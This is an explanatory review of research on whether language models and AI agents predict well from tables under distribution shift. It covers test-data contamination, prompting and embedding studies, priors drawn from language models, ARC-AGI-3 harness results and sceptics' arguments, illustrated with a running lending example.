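A language model may have been trained on a public table, including its outcomes, so it can appear to generalise when it is only reproducing memorised outcomes. This is a particular problem in tests of distribution shift. A tester who trains a boosted tree only on rows from Ohio knows that it wasn't trained on the Texan outcomes, but a language model may have memorised the rows from both states. Its performance gap between the states would then be small because of memorisation, which wouldn't help it predict outcomes for next year's applicants.

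Gorla and Puduppully found evidence of this by searching T4 for test data from the datasets on which Tabula-8B scored best. Eight of the ten best-scoring datasets had some form of contamination. For one table on women's employment, T4 contained all 753 test rows with their outcomes, and Tabula-8B was 99.6% accurate. Some rows of Bitcoin prices appeared in up to four places, each time with the closing price the model had to predict.

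Removing exact copies would not solve the whole problem. In another dataset, the task is to predict the day of the week of an exercise session from its date. None of the dataset's rows turned up in T4, but a search for one of the dates together with "Tuesday" found 844 matches in unrelated tables, so the model could have memorised the answer without seeing the dataset. Tabula-8B's developers had acknowledged that up to a third of their test tables might occur in T4, but argued that the effect was small. Gorla and Puduppully searched only for the best-scoring datasets, so their results don't show how common contamination is in the rest.

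Such searches require the training text, which developers of commercial models seldom publish. Researchers can instead alter a table so that remembered values no longer match. Bordt and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could reproduce some popular tables word for word. Accuracy fell by 6 points. Researchers can also test only on tables published after the model was trained.

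Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) used a different test on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They removed all rows of one class from the training table and asked the model to classify those rows. Eight conventional classifiers scored zero, since they can't predict a class missing from their training data. Claude recovered nearly all the original labels in two famous tables, on iris flowers and breast cancer.

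Memorisation is a likely explanation for tables this famous, but the test doesn't prove it. If the prompt contains flowers labelled 0 and 1, and the new flowers resemble neither group, a careful reader could guess that they belong to a class labelled 2 without having seen the table. Garnelo and Czarnecki left the suspect tables out of their main tests, so this objection doesn't affect those results.

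### Too many columns

For the main tests, Garnelo and Czarnecki put the whole training table and the test rows into one message and let Claude Opus 4.6 answer without tools. On a scale where 0 is the constant rule and 1 is the best of the eight conventional classifiers, Claude averaged about 0.42 over 11 small datasets. They then tested five possible causes of its low score:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
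|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move the classes apart | Claude improved less than any other method |
| Text obscures the columns | Include the answer as a column | Claude copied it almost perfectly, even among about 60 columns |
| The numbers are too long | Round them to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No effect |
| Each message asks for too many predictions | Ask for a half or a quarter as many | No improvement |
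| There are too many columns | Replace the columns with random mixtures of them, and vary how many | Claude got worse with more columns |

The last test varied the number of columns, using 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the original number. Every conventional method stayed level or improved as columns were added, but with 16 or more, Claude did no better than the constant rule on most of the datasets. The same decline occurred when Garnelo and Czarnecki expanded artificial two-column tables to as many as 64 columns. Each new column was a combination of the original two, so the expansion neither added nor removed information.

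With two columns, Claude's predictions matched those of a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the outcome of the most similar training row, on 91% of points. If Claude also behaved this way outside the training range, its predictions there would be flat, like a tree-based model's, but all the test points lay within that range. On the real datasets, none of 252 versions of conventional models agreed with Claude more than 65% of the time. The number of columns predicts when Claude fails, but the mechanism is unknown.

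These experiments measure how well a language model learns from numbers. They leave little room for background knowledge, because a random mixture of age and blood pressure has no meaningful name. The ban on tools also matters in practice, because a language model that can run code could train a boosted tree. Without tools, cost and table size are serious limits. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), while the largest Claude models accept about one million.

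The study includes no distribution shift. Its main results cover a single model, and the only other model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was tested only on the two-column tasks. The results may not hold for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Garnelo and Czarnecki also developed Nexus, a tabular foundation model, so they have an interest in the conclusion that tables need specialised models.

### Predicting with few or no labelled rows

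A lender entering a new state may prefer zero-shot predictions because they use no source rows, so unrepresentative source rows can't bias them. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) measured how well such predictions work. Their benchmark, TabLens, covers 99 datasets and five language models: GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7B, 8B and 14B), and GLM-4.7-Flash. It tests how models perform when labels are scarce and doesn't test distribution shift.

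On 32 real tables, GPT-4o mini with no labelled rows did almost as well as TabPFN-3 Plus with 16. The paper gives their ROC-AUCs as 0.722 and 0.732 in one place, and as 0.712 and 0.753 in another.

Column names and a description of the task both helped. The table gives the average zero-shot ROC-AUC on 24 of the tables.

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither column names nor task description | 0.625 | 0.596 |
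| Column names only | 0.682 | 0.678 |
| Both | 0.728 | 0.733 |

This is good evidence that language models use the meaning of columns, but the scores are probably too high. Whenever a ROC-AUC was below 0.5, Grushina and colleagues replaced it with one minus that value, which assumes the user would know to reverse the predictions. A user without labelled rows can't know this. With 50 defaulters and 50 repayers in the test set, random guesses would score about 0.55 on average under this procedure, and no model could appear worse than chance.

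The same problem affects the paper's advice on when to use zero-shot prediction. Grushina and colleagues recommend it for tables below a complexity threshold that they estimated from artificial tables. The columns of these tables presumably have no real-world meaning, so without labelled rows a language model has no basis for matching values to outcomes. Scores above 0.5 may therefore come mostly from the reversals.

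Language models also gained less from additional labelled rows than TabPFN-3 Plus did. GPT-4o mini's ROC-AUC rose by 0.038 with the first four rows, but by 0.018 between eight rows and 64. TabPFN-3 Plus improved from 0.696 with four rows to 0.845 with 64. Language models had a clearer advantage on eight industrial datasets with columns of free text, such as product reviews. Using only the text, GPT-4o mini scored 0.687 without labelled rows, compared with 0.539 for TabPFN-3 Plus with 16 labelled rows.

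### Embeddings under concept shift

Zeng and colleagues tested language-model embeddings on WhyShift's three census outcomes (income, public health insurance, and whether the person lived at the same address a year earlier), where concept shift usually caused most of the loss. For each outcome, they trained on one American state and tested on another, giving 7,650 pairs in total. They used e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct to turn each row into 4,096 numbers, then trained a small neural network on 20,000 embedded rows from the source state.

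They compared this network with boosted trees and other methods on the original columns. They scored each method by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives both outcomes equal weight. The table covers only pairs where the best method led the runner-up by more than one point.

| Outcome | Embedding network best | Embedding network best after fine-tuning on 32 target rows |
|---|---|---|
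| Income | 85% of pairs | 86% |
| Same address | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

Every method used 32 labelled target rows to choose its settings, so even the first column of results does not show performance without target labels. Fine-tuning used another 32 labelled target rows, which the boosted trees did not get.

The embeddings helped most on the address task. Among the 500 pairs with the most concept shift, they raised the neural network's score by 9.9 points compared with the same kind of network trained on the original columns. The gain on income was 2.4 points, and on public insurance the score fell. Fine-tuning then raised the insurance score by 5.4 points, which put the network 2.2 points ahead of XGBoost. Over all the insurance pairs, fine-tuning added only 1.2 points. Some of the gain may come from learning how common the outcome is in the target, which doesn't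 require knowing what the columns mean.

Zeng and colleagues also gave the network an embedding of a Wikipedia description of each state's economy. With fine-tuning, this raised the average insurance score by 1.4 points but lowered the address score. The inconsistent results aren't surprising, because all the training rows for a pair come from one state and have the same description, so the network can't learn how different descriptions should change its predictions. Training on several states at once would give the method a better chance.

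The study also tried prompting GPT-4o mini with 32 labelled target rows and no source rows. The prompted model did much worse than the fine-tuned network, but the network had the advantage of 20,000 source rows.

### Learning from unrepresentative samples

If background knowledge helps under shift, it should help most when the training rows misrepresent the population. In *INCONVENIENT*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this case from 200 public tables. They fit a linear model to half of each table, then select rows from that half until a chosen column's weight becomes larger, becomes smaller or changes sign. Models train on the selected rows and are tested on the other half of the table.

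Selection could do the same to the lending table, where 60% of high-debt and 10% of low-debt borrowers default. Suppose a sample keeps 20 of the 120 high-debt defaulters, all 80 high-debt repayers, all 80 low-debt defaulters and 120 of the 720 low-debt repayers. The default rate in the sample is then 20% for high debt and 40% for low debt. A model trained on this sample ranks borrowers in the wrong order, and its ROC-AUC on the full population is 0.25 instead of 0.75. Nothing in the sample reveals the mistake, but anyone who knows that higher debt usually makes default more likely would suspect it.

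The benchmark's full title mentions assessing language models, but the paper does not test any as predictors. Its seven baselines are three kinds of boosted trees, random forests, multilayer perceptrons, linear models and TabPFN. None was robust to training on the selected rows, which lowered their average ROC-AUC by 0.18 to 0.24, and R² on numerical outcomes by 0.35 to 0.45.

These losses overstate the effect of an ordinary biased sample. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues discarded every sample that lowered performance by less than 0.1. Some of the loss also comes from having fewer rows, because the selected samples can be as small as a tenth of the training half, while the comparison models train on all of it. Few real samples are biased as deliberately as these, because the procedure uses the outcomes to pick the rows that distort a relation most.

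The only language model in the paper is Claude Haiku 4.5, which looked at the weights of linear models trained on distorted samples and picked the five most suspicious. Its picks included 37% of the five weights that had changed most, compared with 17% for random picks. This is weak evidence of background knowledge, because large weights tend to change by large amounts, so picking the five largest might also beat chance. The paper doesn't compare Claude with this rule.

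An earlier paper from the same group, *What LLMs Know but Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026), does use a language model to improve predictions under shift. Its method, LoID, gives the model unfinished sentences such as "The impact of debt on default is" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If "positive" is three times as likely, the estimated weight for debt is log 3, or about 1.1. LoID averages these estimates over many phrasings and treats a larger spread among them as greater uncertainty. A Bayesian linear or logistic regression uses the results as its prior and updates it with the training rows.

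Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tested LoID on 15 tables by leaving certain groups out of the training rows and testing on the whole population. For diabetes, the training rows included only patients with normal blood sugar. These rows can't show the effect of high blood sugar, but the text used to train a language model describes it. On average, LoID recovered 42% of the performance lost by leaving groups out. If the ROC-AUC had fallen from 0.80 to 0.70, this would raise it to about 0.74. LoID also did better on 13 of the 15 tables than a method in which the language model was given the same training rows and made the predictions itself.

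This supports using language models as a source of knowledge for simpler models, but the comparison includes only linear models and language models, not boosted trees. LoID's scale is also questionable, because a strong preference for the word "positive" may reflect the language model's confidence in an effect's direction rather than the effect's size. Memorisation may also have contributed to the results on the fourteen public tables, but not on the fifteenth, a private table of 508 cancer patients.

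Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, ask language models for the weights directly and repeat the question to see how much the answers vary. Their regression then minimises

loss on the source rows + (λ/2) Σⱼ (βⱼ − μⱼ)²

where βⱼ is the weight of column j and μⱼ is the language model's suggestion. (Other versions give more influence to the suggestions that vary less.) Ordinary ridge regression is the special case in which every μⱼ is zero. Suppose the source rows alone give debt a weight of 0.2 and the language model suggests 1. A penalty that moves the weight halfway to its goal would give 0.6, compared with 0.1 for ridge regression.

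The suggestions improved predictions for the target on four of five datasets, lowering the mean squared error by up to 7.9%. Shuffling the suggestions between columns or flipping their signs showed that the benefit depended on their content, not only on their size. But on three datasets, the suggestions helped just as much on new source rows, so the language model was mostly making up for a shortage of training data. The suggestions clearly improved transfer to the target only on a dataset large enough to remove that shortage.

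Langseth and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation on source rows, which limits how much the method can help under concept shift. If the true weight of debt is 0.2 in the source and 1 in the target, a suggested weight of 1 makes predictions for the source worse. Cross-validation will then tend to give a small λ, so the suggestion will have little effect even though it is exactly right for the target.

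## What adaptability means for general-purpose AI

In most of the experiments on language models and tables, the model answered a prompt or suggested some weights. Newer general-purpose systems also write and run programs, search the web and learn games they have never seen. This suggests an argument that they avoid the problems of tabular models:

1. Supervised tabular models fail on unfamiliar data.
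2. General-purpose systems handle tasks they were not trained on.
3. General-purpose systems therefore escape the limits of tabular models.

Tabular models often lose accuracy on new populations, though the TableShift baselines predicted sepsis as well in new hospitals as in old ones. These losses have different causes. A decision tree's output is flat beyond its last split because of how trees work, so a different learner might do better with the same rows. But if identical inputs could lead to opposite outcomes in the new population, no learner is guaranteed to do well without information about that population. A general-purpose system can avoid that loss only by getting information that the tabular model didn't have.

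The claim about general-purpose systems is vague, because "handling" a new task can mean at least four things:

| Meaning | Example for a lender entering Texas | Source of information about Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Answering an unseen task directly | The system reads an application and predicts default | Text it was trained on |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | The user adds 30 Texan loans with their outcomes | The examples |
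| Learning by acting in a new environment | The system approves some loans and sees who repays | The results of its own actions |
| Gathering data or refitting a model with tools | The system reads about Texan debt law, asks for a savings column and trains new boosted trees | Outside sources |

TabPFN also learns from examples in the prompt, so this ability doesn't set general-purpose systems apart. On tables, GPT-4o mini gained less than TabPFN-3 Plus from extra examples, though it did fairly well with none.

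Companies make stronger claims about how general-purpose models adapt to tasks outside tabular data. Anthropic says its model Claude Fable 5.2 is much better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It scored 64.9% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. But a model that wasn't explicitly trained on a task can still have been trained on a lot of similar material, and outsiders can't check how much.

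### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known evidence for learning by acting comes from ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks by the AI researcher François Chollet. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two systems reach 75% accuracy at a lender's new branch, one after 50 local loans and the other after 5,000. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

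ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, applies this idea to simple games. At each step, the system gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with a human baseline. A system scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation behind the benchmark tested about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so a score of 100% is a higher standard than average human play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

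The table shows results on non-public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best model at the release scored about 0.5%.

| Model | Results reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at release | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
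| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small news site. A winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), confirms some of the article's other figures but doesn't mention these models.

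A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information it keeps between moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI found in July that these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. Without them, the model had to work out again how the game worked before every move.

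Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. These scores therefore measure the model and its harness together, which is reasonable for a test of learning, since a system that forgets what it finds can't learn much by acting.

OpenAI and ARC Prize interpret the September results differently. OpenAI writes in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Its comparison table lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the increase is still large, from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may look back on Astra as the model with which artificial general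 intelligence (AGI) arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

ARC Prize agrees that Astra is a major advance. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. But it does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

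ARC Prize's caution seems right. A high score also doesn't require a general-purpose system. Faisal reports that in a separate competition, a team called Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an open-source system that runs offline. Developers who know the format can prepare for it without seeing the individual games. According to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), earlier versions of the benchmark became vulnerable to overfitting as training data began to target them.

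### From games to loans

In these games, an action has the same effect every time, and the result is visible at once. Feedback from lending is much slower and noisier. Suppose a system doesn't know whether the default rate among high-debt applicants is still 60% or has fallen to 20% because of the new public scheme. It could lend to 11 such applicants and conclude that the rate has fallen if at most three default. This rule would be right 97% of the time if the rate is still 60%, and 84% if it is 20%.

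Eleven loans is not many, but their outcomes might take years to observe. If the default rate is still 60%, about seven of the loans will probably default. The experiment doesn't require a general-purpose system, since any lender could run it and retrain a tree on the results.

A test with simulated robots is somewhat closer to distribution shift, because the room layouts and lighting changed between practice and evaluation. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave each of nine language models five practice runs per task and let them save instructions for themselves before the evaluation. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse, and that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. No model got any laundry into a washing machine, and together the models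 racked only five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials.

These results show that the models can carry some skills over to changed scenes. They don't measure the shift gap, because the article gives no scores for unchanged scenes. The robots had trouble grasping objects, so the models might have failed at the laundry in a familiar room too.

### The sceptics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise a little way beyond their training examples and make systematic errors farther out. In one of his experiments, a network trained only on even numbers learned a basic mathematical rule that it could apply to new even numbers but not to odd ones. If the numbers are written in binary, every even number ends in 0, so the network cannot learn from its training examples what a 1 in the last place means. The unused Texas column presents the same difficulty.

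In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus attributes such errors to the local way networks learn, and thinks current AI has the same weakness. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, cites as further evidence an Apple study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models failed on classic problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs.

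Developers rarely publish the training data of commercial models, so it is hard to tell whether a problem is outside a model's training distribution. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this difficulty by training language models from scratch in an artificial environment. The researchers could then vary how far the test questions were from the training data in task, length and format. A length test, for example, might give a model four-step problems after it had trained only on three-step ones. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution, because it reproduces patterns from the training examples.

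Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, found a related weakness in existing models. When they varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty, reasoning models did clearly better than other language models, but their performance still fluctuated strongly between versions. Nezhurina et al. suggest that leaked test questions may make models look more reliable on standard benchmarks than they are.

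When a model is trained on a huge amount of text, that text will include something similar to most test questions, so success on them is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar ones. Models fail when researchers control the training data and can be sure that the questions are unfamiliar.

### Replies to the sceptics

Models may fail on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles because of accumulated slips rather than a failure to grasp the rule. A puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. A system that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 without an error in only 36% of attempts. A short program also solves the puzzle at any size, so a model that can run code needs to write only the program. Sceptics can fairly answer that someone who understood the rule would notice and correct most slips.

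In the experiments with models trained from scratch, unlike in tests of commercial models, the researchers know exactly what is in the training data, but the data cover only one artificial environment. These experiments therefore can't show whether broad training teaches more general methods. Broad training also leaves fewer tasks outside the training distribution, which is an advantage, but it won't help a lender deal with a law passed after training ends.

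The ARC-AGI-3 results are the strongest evidence against Marcus's argument, since models improved from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months on games that were not public. But the newer models may have trained on many similar games, so the results don't refute him.

The two sides are also mostly talking about different kinds of adaptability. The sceptics' experiments test whether a fixed model gives the right answer to an unfamiliar question. In ARC-AGI-3, the system can try an action, see the result and adjust its approach, so it collects data about the unfamiliar situation. A network could generalise as poorly as Marcus believes and still be part of an agent that learns new games quickly. An agent that can't collect any Texan outcomes has to rely on what it learned earlier.

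### Comparing like with like

Comparisons between a tabular model and an agent are often unfair, because the agent has access to more information. In the earlier example, 60% of high-debt applicants default in Ohio but only 35% in Texas, because more Texans have savings. A tree trained in Ohio without a savings column predicts default for every high-debt applicant. An agent might realise that savings matter and ask for that data.

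| System | Accuracy on high-debt Texans |
|---|---|
| Tree trained in Ohio without savings | 35% |
| Tree retrained on Texan outcomes without savings | 65% |
| Agent that asks for savings and knows their effect | 71% |
| Tree retrained in Ohio with savings | 71% |

The agent beats the original tree by 36 points because it has an extra column, and a tree with the same column does just as well. The agent's skill is knowing which column to ask for. This is useful, since a lender without an experienced analyst might never have thought of it. A fair test would measure this skill separately, by comparing the agent's choice of columns with a human analyst's.

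OpenAI claims some adaptability for GPT-6 Astra, saying that it asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. The company supports this claim with examples of everyday tasks, not measurements on tabular data.

*What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the paper on the LoID method, distinguishes approaches to distribution shift by where they get the information to compensate for unrepresentative training data. Methods that use only the observed sample can't supply information about regions the sample doesn't cover, and neither can an agent that has only the sample, without column names or tools.

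Rezaeimanesh and colleagues summarise the theory of biased samples in the paper on the INCONVENIENT benchmark. If selection into the sample depends only on the inputs, importance weights can correct the bias. If it also depends on the outcome, the true relation between inputs and outcome can't be recovered from the sample alone, and an agent would need background knowledge or a few representative rows.

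Testing Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness cost about $26,000 at its highest reasoning setting, while a boosted tree can score thousands of loan applications for almost nothing. A comparison should therefore also report what each system's computation, labels and purchased data cost.

### Agents that build models

An agent can write a program to make predictions instead of making them itself. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which language models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games this way, compared with 13.33% on the official harness. ARC Prize has not verified the result. The score is also somewhat inflated, because games with scores below 80 got a second run at a higher reasoning setting, and the better score counted.

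ARC Prize saw similar behaviour when it gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and moving patrols, and compare its predictions with what it observed. A lender facing concept shift also needs to predict, check and revise, but it gets feedback much more slowly.

There is less evidence about agents working with ordinary data:

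| Test | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 40.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 34.7% for Claude Fable 5, 30.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI does not describe the tasks in its announcement |
| AA-AnalystAgent, from Artificial Analysis | GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts | Picking the right figures from real spreadsheets and reports |

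Both sets of scores come from OpenAI, the second as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Neither test is known to involve distribution shift. There may be no published test in which agents build a tabular model that is then scored on a different population.

Such a test would be informative, because an agent could easily make the usual mistakes. If it tunes boosted trees on a random split, the model will have the same flat predictions and overly optimistic test score as one built by a person. A good agent might instead notice the dates in the table and split by time, or warn that the table contains no Texans. In either case, the lender is left with an ordinary frozen model unless the agent keeps monitoring it and collecting outcomes.

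INCONVENIENT, which provides about 15,500 deliberately biased training sets, could serve as a starting point. Under its rules, the model gets no unlabelled rows from the full population and no description of the bias, so every system starts with the same information. But the tables are public, and an agent with web access could download the complete originals, including the test outcomes. Preventing this would require either private tables or an agent without web access, which couldn't look up the outside information that is supposed to be its advantage.
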